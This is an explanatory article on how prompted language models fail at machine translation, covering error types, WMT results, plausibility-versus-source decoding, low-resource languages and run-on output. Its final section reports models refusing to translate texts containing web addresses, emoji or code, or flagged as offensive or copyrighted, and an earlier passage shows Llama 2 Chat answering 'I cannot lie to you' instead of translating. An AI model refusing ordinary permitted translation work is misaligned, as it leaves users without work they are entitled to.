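# How few-shot prompted language models fail at machine translation

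## Translating by prompt, and the kinds of error it makes

Machine translation uses computers to turn text in one language, the source, into text in another, the target. For years the standard tool was a neural network trained only to translate, on millions of pairs of translated sentences. Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of general text, can also translate. The user writes a prompt, which contains a request or a few example translations followed by a new sentence, and the model continues the text with a translation of that sentence.

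Translation by prompt is now common and often very good, but it fails in recognisable ways. Some outputs are not translations at all, or are in the wrong language. Others read smoothly but omit a sentence or give a date that is off by ninety years.

### How a prompt produces a translation

The usual few-shot prompt, meaning one that includes worked examples, has this form:

`[source language]: X1 [target language]: Y1 … [source language]: X [target language]:`

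X1 is a sentence and Y1 is its translation. Such a pair is called a demonstration, and a prompt may contain one demonstration or twenty. X is the new sentence to translate, and the prompt ends where its translation should begin. Prompting without demonstrations is called zero-shot prompting.

To go from German to English one might write "German: Guten Morgen. English: Good morning. German: Wo ist der Bahnhof? English:" and hand that to the model. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one (often simply the likeliest), adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole translation y1 … yn is therefore a product:

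P(y1 | prompt) × P(y2 | prompt, y1) × … × P(yn | prompt, y1 … yn−1)

This procedure is not specific to translation. The model outputs "Where is the station?" because each earlier German sentence in the prompt is followed by an English sentence with the same meaning, which makes the English translation the most likely continuation.

Nothing makes the model stop when it finishes the translation. Given the pattern in the prompt, it will most likely write another "German:" and a new German sentence. Whoever runs the model therefore has to cut the output at a set point, such as the first line break, the next source-language label or the end-of-text token, with a cap on length as a backstop. But if a correct translation contains a line break, cutting at the first one discards the rest, and the model appears to have omitted it.

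Dedicated translation models, such as Meta's NLLB and M2M-100, are trained on translated pairs. An encoder turns the source text into a set of vectors, and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time, using those vectors at every step. A tag sets the output language. In a prompted language model, the source is instead part of the same text as the labels, the demonstrations and the output so far.

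A base model has been trained only to continue text, so it needs a pattern to continue. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on requests and good answers to them, so a plain request is enough, and the model normally closes its answer with an end marker. Prompts for instruction-tuned models can still include the old labels. The University of Amsterdam's prompt in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) asks for a single translation on the first line and nothing after it, then ends with the two language names.

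Developers have also trained a growing number of language models further on translation, including Tencent's Hy-MT series and Google's TranslateGemma. These models are built like general language models but intended for translation, like NLLB, so the categories are easy to mix up when comparing "LLMs" with "translation models".

### The scores

BLEU counts the sequences of up to four words that an output shares with a human reference translation, and gives a score out of 100. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to score an output against both the source and a reference. In MQM, professional translators mark every error and give it a type and a severity, and the weighted errors add up to a score. BLEU takes the least work to run and is the crudest of the three. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the field's main annual comparison,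 notes that surface measures like it agree poorly with human judgement.

### What went wrong with GLM-130B

Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023) give an early and still useful list of failures in *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*. They tested GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter base model trained on Chinese and English text. They compressed its weights to four bits each and had it translate among English, German and Chinese.

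They first compared six zero-shot templates. The best used only language labels, written in English, and had an average COMET score of 38.78 over six language pairs. A template without labels, which put "Translate from [source language] to [target language]" after the sentence, averaged −113.80 (the COMET version they used can go below zero). A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it won't necessarily respond to a request by carrying it out.

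Adding demonstrations raised the average COMET score on a test set of Wikipedia-style sentences from 33.92 with none to 48.29 with one and 51.11 with five, while BLEU rose only from 24.08 to 27.46. Results varied widely with the choice of demonstrations. A lucky choice of five could beat a poor choice of twenty, and mismatched sentence pairs generally made translations worse. Much of the improvement was in translation into Chinese, where the zero-shot model tended to write traditional characters mixed with garbage, while the references used simplified characters.

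Zhang and colleagues then read GLM-130B's outputs. The model sometimes returned nothing or text in the wrong language, and they classed both as rejecting the task. Its translations also left out parts of the source, copied source phrases, mixed languages, got names and dates wrong, and included made-up content. They described a "prompt trap", which arises when the sentence to be translated contains wording from the template, and found direct translation between German and Chinese so weak that going through English worked better. Their discussion shows that one model from 2022 made these errors, but not how often.

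One of their examples contains several of the errors in a single sentence. The Chinese source cites a count of Tibetan antelopes by the Hoh Xil management office of the Yangtze section of Sanjiangyuan National Park. According to the source, the number of returning animals has generally risen each year, and 4,860 came back in 2019, 338 more than in 2018.

With one demonstration in its prompt, GLM-130B began "According to the" and then copied the office's name in the original 22 Chinese characters instead of translating it. It went on to write that the number of antelopes "has been on the rise since 2018, with 4,860 re-migrating in 2109", and that the increase was 338 "compared to 2808".

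The translation gets both counts right but both years in the final comparison wrong. It gives 2018 correctly a few words earlier, so the model evidently carried that year over from the source at least once. The source gives no starting point for the rise and mentions 2018 only as the year before. Zhang and colleagues marked the copied name and the wrong dates as errors, and part of the output as a misunderstanding of the source.

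BLEU is a poor measure of a translation with one serious error. If an otherwise perfect translation has 2109 instead of 2019, it loses credit only for that word and the few word sequences that contain it.

### Questions that sort the errors

The example suggests an order in which to check any output.

| Question | Error, if the check fails | The antelope sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model translate, and do nothing else? | Refusal (a declined or empty output); overgeneration (text around or after the translation) | Passes |
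| Is the output in the language, script and variety that the user asked for? | Off-target output | Passes: it is English |
| Does every word belong to that language? | Copying; code-switching | Fails: the office's name is in Chinese |
| Is everything in the source there? | Omission | Doubtful: "year by year" has gone |
| Are names, dates, numbers and units right? | Entity error | Fails: 2109 and 2808 |
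| Is there anything that the source does not support? | Hallucination | Fails, on one reading: "since 2018" |

The order matters because an early failure can make the later questions pointless. An empty output, for example, has no dates to check. From the third question on, several failures can occur together, and a single fault may count under two headings. The Chinese name counts as copying because it comes straight from the prompt, and as code-switching because it mixes languages in the output. Stray Russian words would count only as code-switching if the prompt contained no Russian. A model that repeats the entire source has both copied it and failed the language check.

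Two other pairs of error types need a rule to separate them. Overgeneration is extra text outside the translation, such as a comment, a second version, or a new made-up pair of source sentence and translation, while hallucination is content inside the translation that appears to come from the source but doesn't. An entity error has a counterpart in the source, as when the model writes 2109 for 2019, whereas a date with no counterpart would be a hallucination.

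The rules do not settle every case. "Since 2018" could be an invented starting date, or it could be a mistranslation of the Chinese for "year by year", in which case nothing was omitted or added. Annotators could defend either reading, and a study's error rates will depend a little on which they choose.

The questions also leave out ordinary mistranslation, such as a wrong word sense or a misread construction, which is probably the largest class of error. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team used an automatic judge to analyse 5,000 real-world outputs of its previous translation model, and found accuracy errors in 56.0% and omissions or additions in 21.2%. Dedicated models and human translators also mistranslate, so we learn less about prompting from these errors.

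### Prompted models against dedicated ones

Prompted models now rank much higher among translation systems than they did when GLM-130B was released. The best record of this change is the general translation task of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which people judge how dozens of systems translate new test texts each year. In 2024, a general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, performed best overall (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2024).

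The organisers of the 2025 WMT shared task deliberately picked harder texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers 60 systems, most of them ranked by Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark each error as minor or major and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the organisers prompted zero-shot to translate whole documents at a time, won in 14 language pairs. The professional human translations reached the top group, within which there was no statistically clear winner, in only six of 15 pairs.

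All but one of the outside entries used language models. The organisers added one dedicated translation model, NLLB, for comparison. Its best placing was between eighth and tenth, for English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal.

Those results have large exceptions. For English into Icelandic, the human translation beat Gemini by 20 points. For English into Maasai, the best system averaged 11.5 out of 100, so no system could really do it. Several entries also contained wrong-language output and copied source text, two years after Zhang and colleagues described these errors.

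Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), who had entered the task themselves, recomputed the 2026 standings in *In the Blind* from the human scores released with the official findings. Human translation from scratch came first. The six strongest competing systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen, GPT-5.5 and UvA-MT. Gemini and GPT-5.5 are general models. TRIVE and Wayfinder are agent systems, judging by their titles in the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. Wayfinder's title describes combining several candidate translations, followed by a check. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes Lumen as a 14-billion-parameter language model with further training for translation.

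Encoder-decoder models are no longer among the best systems. It is less clear whether general models beat language models trained for translation. Kanojia and colleagues pooled translations from seven models and used an automatic score to choose among them. When the chosen translations came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, human judges rated them within about two points of the six leaders. Those from open models such as TranslateGemma or HY-MT1.5 trailed by 14 to 17 points. But the judges saw only the chosen translations, so this gap doesn't measure the overall quality of those models. Lumen, which had the same kind of training, stayed within about three points of Gemini throughout.

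The same experiment suggests that demonstrations have lost much of their use for the strongest models. Five demonstrations had raised GLM-130B's score by 17 COMET points. But when Kanojia and colleagues added five to a prompt that already asked for an analysis of the source, GPT-5.5's average on MetricX, an automatic error score, stayed at 4.45, and Gemini's got very slightly worse.

Newer models have only automatic scores so far. On the 2026 test set, Tencent's team had two language models grade each translation out of 100. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.49, Claude Opus 5.5 89.19 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.10, against 85.63 for Tencent's own Hy-MT3 and 66.53 for Microsoft Translator. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two graders and also received the highest score, 92.57. On a second automatic metric with a different grader, GPT-6.1 Sol narrowly led Hy-MT3, 81.73 to 81.07, and Microsoft Translator was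 still about 14 points behind.

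## Why a language model loses hold of the source

The common explanation for errors like those in the antelope sentence is that a prompted language model gives too much weight to what text is likely and too little to the sentence it has to translate. Zhang and colleagues listed "overly relying on a language model" among GLM-130B's problems, but they didn't test the idea. The explanation is plausible because a language model learns mostly from ordinary text, which isn't paired with a source sentence.

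Researchers have since found ways to test the explanation. It does well on some errors and badly on others.

### Plausibility and evidence

Let x be the source sentence, y a possible output and D the demonstrations. Bayes' rule splits the (log) probability of the output into two parts:

log p(y | x, D) = log p(y | D) + log [ p(x | y, D) / p(x | D) ]

The first term, which we can call plausibility, is how likely y is after those demonstrations, without a source sentence. The second term is the evidence from the source, meaning how much more likely x becomes once we know that y is its translation. It is large when y would translate x and hardly anything else, and zero when x and y are unrelated. Sia, DeLucia and Duh (2023), in *Anti-LM Decoding for Zero-shot In-context Machine Translation*, call this second term by its standard name, pointwise mutual information. With natural logarithms the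 unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The German headline "Mann beißt Hund" means "Man bites dog", but dogs bite people far more often than the reverse. In an example with invented numbers, the only possible outputs are "Man bites dog" and "Dog bites man", and plausibility favours the wrong one by 5 nats, or about 148 to 1. If the evidence from the source favours the right output by 7 nats, that output wins by 2 nats and gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the evidence favours it by only 3 nats, it loses by 2 nats and gets 12%.

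So a fairly small loss of evidence can change the result. A program that always picks the most likely output goes from always translating the headline correctly to never doing so when the evidence drops below 5 nats. A model could therefore translate this headline well from German but reverse its meaning when translating from a language it has seen little of, with equally fluent English both times.

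The identity holds for any probability model, including NLLB, so it can't show by itself that language models rely too much on plausibility, which is a claim about the relative size of the two terms. Plausibility can also improve a translation. *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024) gives an example from speech translation, where a speech recogniser had written "his bala" for "Hezbollah" and "innocence" where the speaker meant innocent people. Llama 3 put "Hezbollah" and "unschuldige Menschen" (innocent people) into its German translation. NLLB stuck more closely to the text it received, producing "seine Bala" and "Unschuld" (innocence), and its translation was worse as a result.

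The same tendency does harm when the source is deliberately wrong. One part of *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test that more than 350 researchers built, has 103 questions in 131 language varieties, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. The researchers wrote the questions in English and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash draft the versions in other languages, with instructions to translate and do nothing else. Native speakers then corrected the drafts.

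When the researchers sent a question and its candidate answers together, they got more hallucinations, including wrong answers that the model had corrected. So they sent every question and answer separately. The question doesn't change the English text of a wrong answer, but it makes the right answer much more plausible. This is close to a real-life "man bites dog", in models far stronger than GLM-130B. However, the researchers mention it only in passing and give no rate, and a chat model may also correct mistakes because its training rewarded helpfulness. With separate translation, questions and answers sometimes disagreed in grammatical gender or in how they wrote a year, and in some languages different items came out in different scripts.

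### What the demonstrations contribute

D appears in both terms of the identity, so demonstrations could help in two ways. They might strengthen the evidence by showing that each output has to match its source, or they might only change what counts as plausible by showing that the next thing to write is, say, a German news sentence.

Zhang and colleagues gave GLM-130B defective demonstrations to find out which parts of a demonstration matter. Some prompts paired source sentences with unrelated target sentences, and others contained sentences in only one of the two languages. Nearly all of these prompts made translation worse, and adding more defective demonstrations made it worse still. The unrelated pairs generally did the most damage. So the pairs have to be translations of each other, and showing the model the two languages and the layout is not enough.

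Demonstrations don't have to be good translations. Zhang and colleagues also had GLM-130B translate single-language sentences zero-shot and used the resulting pairs as demonstrations, which helped even though the machine translations were poor. This worked best with back-translation, where the source side is machine-translated and the target side is genuine text. The results came close to those with real pairs.

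Demonstrations in the wrong language pair also helped. One example from a pair that shared only the source language with the test raised COMET by about 7 points over zero-shot prompting. An example that shared the target language instead raised it by nearly 10 points, and one from the same pair in the opposite direction by nearly 12. Such examples can't teach the model much about the words in the new sentence, but they can show it the task, the format and, to some extent, the languages.

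In *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) took good demonstrations and scrambled the word order of the source sentences and the target sentences separately. They tested mostly on 100 sentences per language pair with text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, and repeated the experiment on later models. When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct translated English into German, intact demonstrations scored 34.21 on COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. Demonstrations with scrambled sources scored slightly better, at 35.20, while those with scrambled targets scored 25.45.

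One study concluded that the most important signal in a demonstration is what the target text looks like. To test this, the researchers had the model write some target-language text and then translate with that text in the prompt. For English into German, text-davinci-002's score rose from 32.29 zero-shot to 37.65, compared with 39 to 40 with real demonstrations. For English into Russian, it rose from 35.39 to 40.67, which was higher than with real demonstrations. Even one random target-language sentence raised the score for both language pairs.

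The scrambled sources are limited evidence, because a scrambled sentence still contains all its words and the model can still match them to the translation beside it. Raunak and colleagues also shuffled whole target sentences among the demonstrations, so that sources and translations no longer matched, and this did more damage as the number of demonstrations grew. That agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings and with Vilar and colleagues' earlier work on Google's PaLM. According to *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (2024), Vilar and colleagues found that translation quality largely follows the quality of the demonstrations.

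The two studies conflict on target-language text alone, which hurt GLM-130B but helped GPT-3. This may not be a deep disagreement, since the models and prompts differed and GLM-130B was a base model. On either account, much of the effect of demonstrations is on the plausibility term. They make text in the right language and format likely, which should prevent refusals and wrong-language output. They should help less with "man bites dog", where both outputs are good English headlines.

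### Subtracting what the model would write anyway

If the trouble is text that the model would find likely whatever the source, we can measure that likelihood and subtract it. This is contrastive decoding. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, score an output Y for a source X like this, and search for the output with the lowest score:

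s(Y, X) = Σᵢ −log ( p(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, X) − λ p(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎, X′) )

Here yᵢ is the i-th token, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the output before it, and X′ is a different source sentence picked at random. The weight λ, which they set to 0.7, controls the size of the penalty. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.5 with either source, while another has 0.3 with the right source and 0.01 with the random one. Ordinary decoding picks the first word. The subtraction leaves the first word with 0.15 and the second with about 0.29, so the second is picked instead.

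One way to suppress output in the wrong language is to keep the source and change only the requested language. When translating "I like apples" into French, the model also computes how likely the same output words would be if the request were for Spanish. The experiments used English and the source language as the contrasting languages, with a small weight of 0.1.

The plausibility term is strictly an average over every possible source sentence. A single random sentence is a crude substitute, but it seems to be enough. Using three random sentences instead of one raised the average chrF2 score by only 0.1 points out of 100. chrF2 measures the overlap in short strings of characters between an output and the reference.

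Sennrich and colleagues tested the method on two dedicated translation models, the 418-million-parameter version of Meta's M2M-100 and SMaLL-100, a compact model distilled from a larger M2M-100. The tests covered 57 language directions, most of them between low-resource languages. As a rough measure of hallucination, they counted outputs that had almost nothing in common with the reference translation (a chrF2 score below 10).

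| | Ordinary decoding | Subtracting another source | Subtracting another source and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100: outputs with chrF2 below 10 | 7.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| SMaLL-100: outputs with chrF2 below 10 | 5.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| M2M-100: outputs stuck in repetition | 9.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| SMaLL-100: outputs stuck in repetition | 5.9% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| M2M-100: outputs in English, of 57,684 | 260 | 375 | 88 |
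| SMaLL-100: outputs in English, of 57,684 | 54 | 78 | 16 |

Most of the worst outputs were therefore about as likely with the wrong source as with the right one, as the explanation predicts. Subtracting the score an output gets with another source made English output more common, and the language penalty was needed to reduce it again. So losing the source and losing the target language are at least partly separate faults.

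The same experiment suggests that translation models can have this problem too, contrary to a popular version of the explanation that limits it to general language models. On one group of low-resource directions, 13.0% of M2M-100's outputs scored below 10, but none did between English and German or French. With no such outputs to fix there, the subtraction slightly lowered M2M-100's average, from 61.3 to 60.7.

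Sennrich and colleagues also tried the language penalty on Llama 2 Chat, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They asked for German translations of English sentences and forced each reply to begin with "Sure, here's the translation:". Even so, English output was very common. Adding a demonstration improved the translations but did not stop the English output. They then applied the penalty, subtracting the model's probabilities for a prompt that requested a "translation" into English. English output generally became rarer as they raised the penalty's weight, while average quality barely changed. The ChrF2 score rose from 52.3 to 52.9 at a weight of 0.5 and fell to 51.5 at 0.9.

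Sia and colleagues instead subtract the model's scores for continuing the bare source sentence, which it would usually do in the source language. The penalty shrinks by 70% with each new token, since a translation that has started in the right language tends to stay in it. They tested this zero-shot on XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2. With ordinary decoding, the 7-billion-parameter versions of XGLM and BLOOM returned nothing, or text in the source language, for between 10% and 45% of sentences. Nearly all the gain came from repairing these failures. Among sentences that the model had already translated, about as many got worse as got better. The method helped less when the prompt included demonstrations, because the models then seldom failed in this way.

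*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each earlier token contributed to each new one as Llama 2 translated. Given a Chinese sentence meaning "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry", the model wrote "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." After the model wrote "Sorry", that word contributed heavily to almost every later word, while the matching parts of the source contributed little.

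They then collected sentences prone to this sort of failure and tried contrastive decoding on them. For English into Chinese, the zero-shot COMET score rose from 42.8 to 53.7 on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Human annotators checked 100 especially suspect outputs and found 64 hallucinations. Every method the researchers proposed cut that number by a factor of at least 2.5.

In the same work, ordinary few-shot prompting, with no change to the decoding, took the English–Chinese score to 73.1. On standard test sets, which were not limited to failures, contrastive decoding barely changed the scores, from 78.7 to 78.5 for English into German and from 83.9 to 84.1 for Chinese into English. Over-reliance on likely text probably explains a good part of the worst outputs from models of 2023 and before, but it doesn't explain much of their average quality.

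This test would also mostly miss over-reliance in which the output follows the source closely but replaces one surprising detail with an ordinary one, like Gemini's corrected answers in Global PIQA. Subtracting a random source penalizes text that would be likely after any sentence, so it detects output that has lost all connection to the source. Neither "Dog bites man" nor "Man bites dog" is likely after "The train is late", so the penalty hardly affects either.

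### Weak languages

The explanation should hold best for low-resource languages. If a model has seen little of the source language, the evidence term shrinks, and the model should be more likely to produce fluent text that has little to do with the source.

*Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation* (2024) reports human error counts for translation from a low-resource language into Spanish. With a basic prompt, 45 of 50 outputs from GPT-3.5 were complete mistranslations or kept only traces of the source. Adding morphological information about how the source words are built reduced this to 11, and switching to GPT-4o with the basic prompt reduced it to 4. Both changes improve access to the source, and both reduced these errors, as predicted. But while some of the bad outputs were deceptively fluent, many were incoherent or ungrammatical, and a model falling back on likely Spanish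 should at least produce good Spanish.

For weakness in the target language, the most useful evidence comes from looking inside the model. A language model computes its next token in a series of layers and converts only the last layer's result into word probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an intermediate layer to show which word is most probable at that stage.

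Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, reading out a next-word prediction from each layer. The model's training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. Their prompts gave four French words with Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur". The lens showed nothing sensible in the first half of the layers. It favoured the English "flower" in the middle layers, and the Chinese 花 took over only in about the last five. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts rather than words of any language, and that these concepts lie closer to English. They prefer this reading to the simpler one that the model translates into English first.

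In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same lens to study at which stage translations fail. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. If the right concept appeared at some layer in any language other than the source, they counted the model as having understood the word. If the final output was still wrong, they attributed the error to the last step, putting the concept into the target language.

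When translating words from Spanish, Llama 3.1 had the right concept at some layer for 75% of words on average, but produced the right target word for 40%. The last step, turning the concept into a target word, caused more than half of all failures in 78% of language pairs for Llama 3.1 and 65% for Aya-23. It caused 91% of Llama 3.1's failures from Spanish into Marathi. Failures can also come earlier. Aya-23, which has no special training in Telugu, never reached the right concept for 74% of words when translating from Telugu into Cebuano. In a smaller check with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the last step failed less often but still caused a large share of the errors.

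The correct intermediate answers were most often in English, at 48.5% for Llama 3.1 and 30.7% for Aya-23. Most of the rest were in other well-supported languages, so it is too simple to say that the models "think in English."

These percentages probably overstate the barrier somewhat, because a word passes the first test if any intermediate layer produces it in any of 35 languages, whereas the final output is a single attempt in one language. Bafna and colleagues also tested only single words, and acknowledge that whole sentences may behave differently. Still, the finding matters because a model that fails at the last step has kept the meaning of the source but can't express it in the target language. Subtracting plausibility can't supply a Marathi word that the model never learned.

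Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measure how well a model covers a language by its "token activation rate". They split 3,000 sentences in the language into tokens with the model's tokenizer, count the distinct tokens, and divide by the size of the vocabulary. For Arabic with a small Qwen3 model, the rate was 2,469 out of 151,669, or 1.63%.

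Across 22 language pairs, the rate correlated positively with COMET scores for nearly all of the systems Qian and Scherrer tested. The correlations ran from about 0.47 to 0.72, apart from one DeepSeek configuration at 0.32. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low rates, and pairs that included them scored badly. Qian and Scherrer also compared the rate with the known make-up of the training data for two models, and the rankings of languages agreed fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.67).

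"Activation" is a slightly misleading name, because the rate is calculated from the tokenizer and the sample text without running the model. Two models with the same tokenizer get the same rate, even if one was trained on far more text in the language. The two NLLB models in the study also did better on language pairs with higher rates, so the pattern is not limited to prompted models. Qian and Scherrer claim only a correlation. The rate may mostly reflect how much data the developers had in a language when they built the model, which affects reading the source as well as writing the target.

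### Causes that have nothing to do with plausibility

Some errors that look like over-reliance, such as the "Sorry, I'm just an AI" output, have other origins. Such sentences are rare in ordinary web text. Llama 2 Chat most likely learned the phrase when its developers trained it to refuse certain requests, and the word "Sorry" triggered it. One can still describe this as a plausible continuation overriding the source, but fixing the cause would require different safety training. More attention to the source would only suppress the output.

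The method of choosing tokens also matters. Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once, so it finds more probable text than taking the most likely token each time. When Sia and colleagues switched Llama 2 to beam search for English into Portuguese, BLEU rose from 35.7 to 36.9. The same switch lowered BLEU from 14.4 to 3.7 for XGLM's 7.5-billion-parameter model. XGLM's more probable outputs were worse, which means the fault was in its probabilities rather than in the search. When Sia and colleagues added their penalty, XGLM scored 27.0 with the same beam search.

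Random sampling also causes errors. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities from which the program draws each token, so the model is more likely to output a reading that it rates as less probable. In the "man bites dog" case with 7 nats of evidence, a temperature of 1.5 would cut the probability of the right reading from 88% to 79%. Qian and Scherrer found that this temperature lowered scores for every language pair, while a temperature of zero gave slightly better scores than the default for nearly all.

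The causes of changed numbers are harder to identify. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists errors in translated versions of standard tests. In a Danish arithmetic problem, "2 miles" became "3 km". In a Danish law question, a 200-acre tract later became 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. Hectares are the more natural unit in Danish, so plausibility may have contributed to the second error. The first looks more like a rounded conversion for Danish readers. A human translator might also do this in a novel, but should not do it in an arithmetic test.

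Finally, a language model can err in the other direction by following the source too literally, which in terms of the identity means giving plausibility too little weight. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) describes models that translate "suffer night blindness" into Chinese with 遭受, a literal match for "suffer" that Chinese speakers don't normally use for an illness. The researchers suggest that these models could write the natural version, but that further training on translation pushed them towards matching the source phrase by phrase.

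## Refusals, replies and run-on text

A prompted model sometimes produces no translation, or surrounds the translation with so much other text that a program can't extract it. It may refuse, overgenerate, or do a different task with the source, such as answering a question in it or writing its next paragraph.

An empty output can have several causes. Base models have no training in refusing requests, so when one returns nothing, the most likely next token was probably a line break or an end marker, and the program cut the output there. Instruction-tuned models are trained to decline certain requests, but they usually explain the refusal in a sentence or two. A commercial provider may also run a separate safety filter that blocks the text before the user sees it. A blank line from a base model looks the same as one from a filter, but a better prompt is much more likely to help with the base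 model.

### Run-on text from base models

BLOOM is an open base model that the BigScience collaboration trained on 46 languages. In *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, Bawden and Yvon (2023) gave it a French sentence about a man who says he designed a Wi-Fi doorbell, followed by "= English:". BLOOM translated the sentence into English, then added "= Spanish:" and a Spanish version, and went on to German and Italian. Such outputs typically continued up to the length limit. BLOOM also translated a French passage about tigers correctly, then continued in French with new sentences about where tigers live and how fast they run.

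Both continuations make sense for a base model. A line with the same sentence in French and English looks like an entry in a multilingual phrase list, where the next item would be the sentence in another language.

Bawden and Yvon dealt with this by truncating each output at the first line break, or at the first equals sign followed by some text and a colon. The table shows BLEU scores before and after truncation for BLOOM, OPT (a base model trained mostly on English) and mT0-XXL (a multilingual model tuned on many tasks written as prompts).

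| Test | BLOOM | OPT | mT0-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English, dialogue, one demonstration | 12.1 → 41.4 | 12.1 → 37.6 | 26.9 → 27.2 |
| French to English, Wikipedia-style sentences, zero-shot | 2.7 → 40.3 | 2.6 → 39.4 | 60.1 → 60.0 |
| Hindi to English, Wikipedia-style sentences, zero-shot | 3.4 → 30.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 59.5 → 59.5 |

Cutting off the run-on text raised BLOOM's score in the dialogue test from 12.05 to 41.36 without changing the translations themselves. If a perfect ten-word translation is followed by seventy other words, at most an eighth of the output's words can match the reference. So BLOOM's original score was low mostly because it failed to stop, and its translations were much better than that score indicated. mT0-XXL's scores hardly changed, presumably because its tuning had taught it to stop after the answer.

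Cutting off the extra text can't repair a bad translation. BLOOM's zero-shot score from English into Hindi rose only from 1.3 to 7.7 after the cut on the Wikipedia-style sentences, and output in the wrong language was also common in that direction. For French into English on the same test set, a single demonstration gave most of the improvement that the cut did, raising the uncut score from 2.7 to 45.6. One demonstration was not enough for dialogue, perhaps partly because chat turns tend to be short, which leaves more room for extra text before the length limit.

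This failure doesn't fit easily with the idea that a language model neglects the source in favour of likely text. The text in extra languages was likely, but BLOOM wrote it only after translating the source.

### Preambles, explanations and second attempts

Chat models run on in a different way, by adding explanations to their translations. Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025), in *Prompting LLMs*, had eight open models translate English into German, French and Spanish with five demonstrations. They counted the outputs that contained a line break, because explanations often start after one. The share was 99% or 100% for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, in two sizes each. It was between 5% and 38% for Mistral, Mixtral and the larger Qwen 2, and zero for the smaller Qwen 2. When the researchers added "output translation only" to the prompt, the share was 3% or less for every model except Mixtral, where it stayed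 at 15% to 20%.

A line break is a rough measure, because an output that only ends with one would count too. Javorský and colleagues also describe the models as not instruction-tuned, which is hard to reconcile with a Llama 3 output that opens "Based on the provided examples, here is a possible translation". A line break, the Spanish translation, and a paragraph about its nuances follow. Cutting this output at the first line break would keep the preamble and remove the translation.

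In another of their examples, the source sentence is about destruction that, "not surprisingly", also endangers the survival of bonobos. Qwen 2 began its German version with "Überraschenderweise" ("surprisingly"), then, after a line break, added a "more accurate translation" that restored the negative. Cutting the output at the line break would keep the version that reverses the meaning and discard the correction.

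Demonstrations sometimes stop the extra text. In *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025), 66% of zero-shot outputs included phrases such as "The translation of the given sentence is", often with an analysis afterwards. With ten demonstrations, the share was 0.18%. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 still added line breaks with five demonstrations, so the effect depends on the model or the prompt. A plain instruction to output only the translation is worth adding in any case.

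In *FILBENCH*, Miranda, Aco and colleagues (2025) test models on Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano. The text-generation part of the benchmark consists of translation, mostly from English. They inspected by hand 100 failures of GPT-4o, which had the best generation score of the 27 models, and attributed 47% to overgeneration, 34% to poor instruction-following and 19% to hallucination. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often GPT-4o failed.

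The categories are also broader than the ones used here. Poor instruction-following includes output in the wrong language. For overgeneration, Miranda and colleagues give an example from SEA-LION, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages. Asked to translate a student's question, "Did you hear the lecture in that class yesterday?", the model replied to it, starting with the Filipino for "OK, I've heard it already" and then rambling on. Some of the 47% may therefore be cases where the model did a task other than translation.

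### Refusals

*On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest study of refusals in translation. It examines the outputs of eight general models on eight language pairs from the 2024 WMT shared task. Each prompt contained three demonstrations, laid out as earlier turns of a conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged refusals, alternative translations and comments, and a manual check found about 90% of the flags correct.

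Refusal was the most common of these behaviours. Models refused some source texts because they looked harmful, offensive or copyrighted, and others because they contained web addresses, emoji, code or other text that isn't ordinary language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most likely to refuse over safety or copyright, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large more often refused the non-language text. GPT-4 and Aya 23 did almost none of this, although Aya 23 and Phi-3 sometimes returned an empty output where other models gave an explanation.

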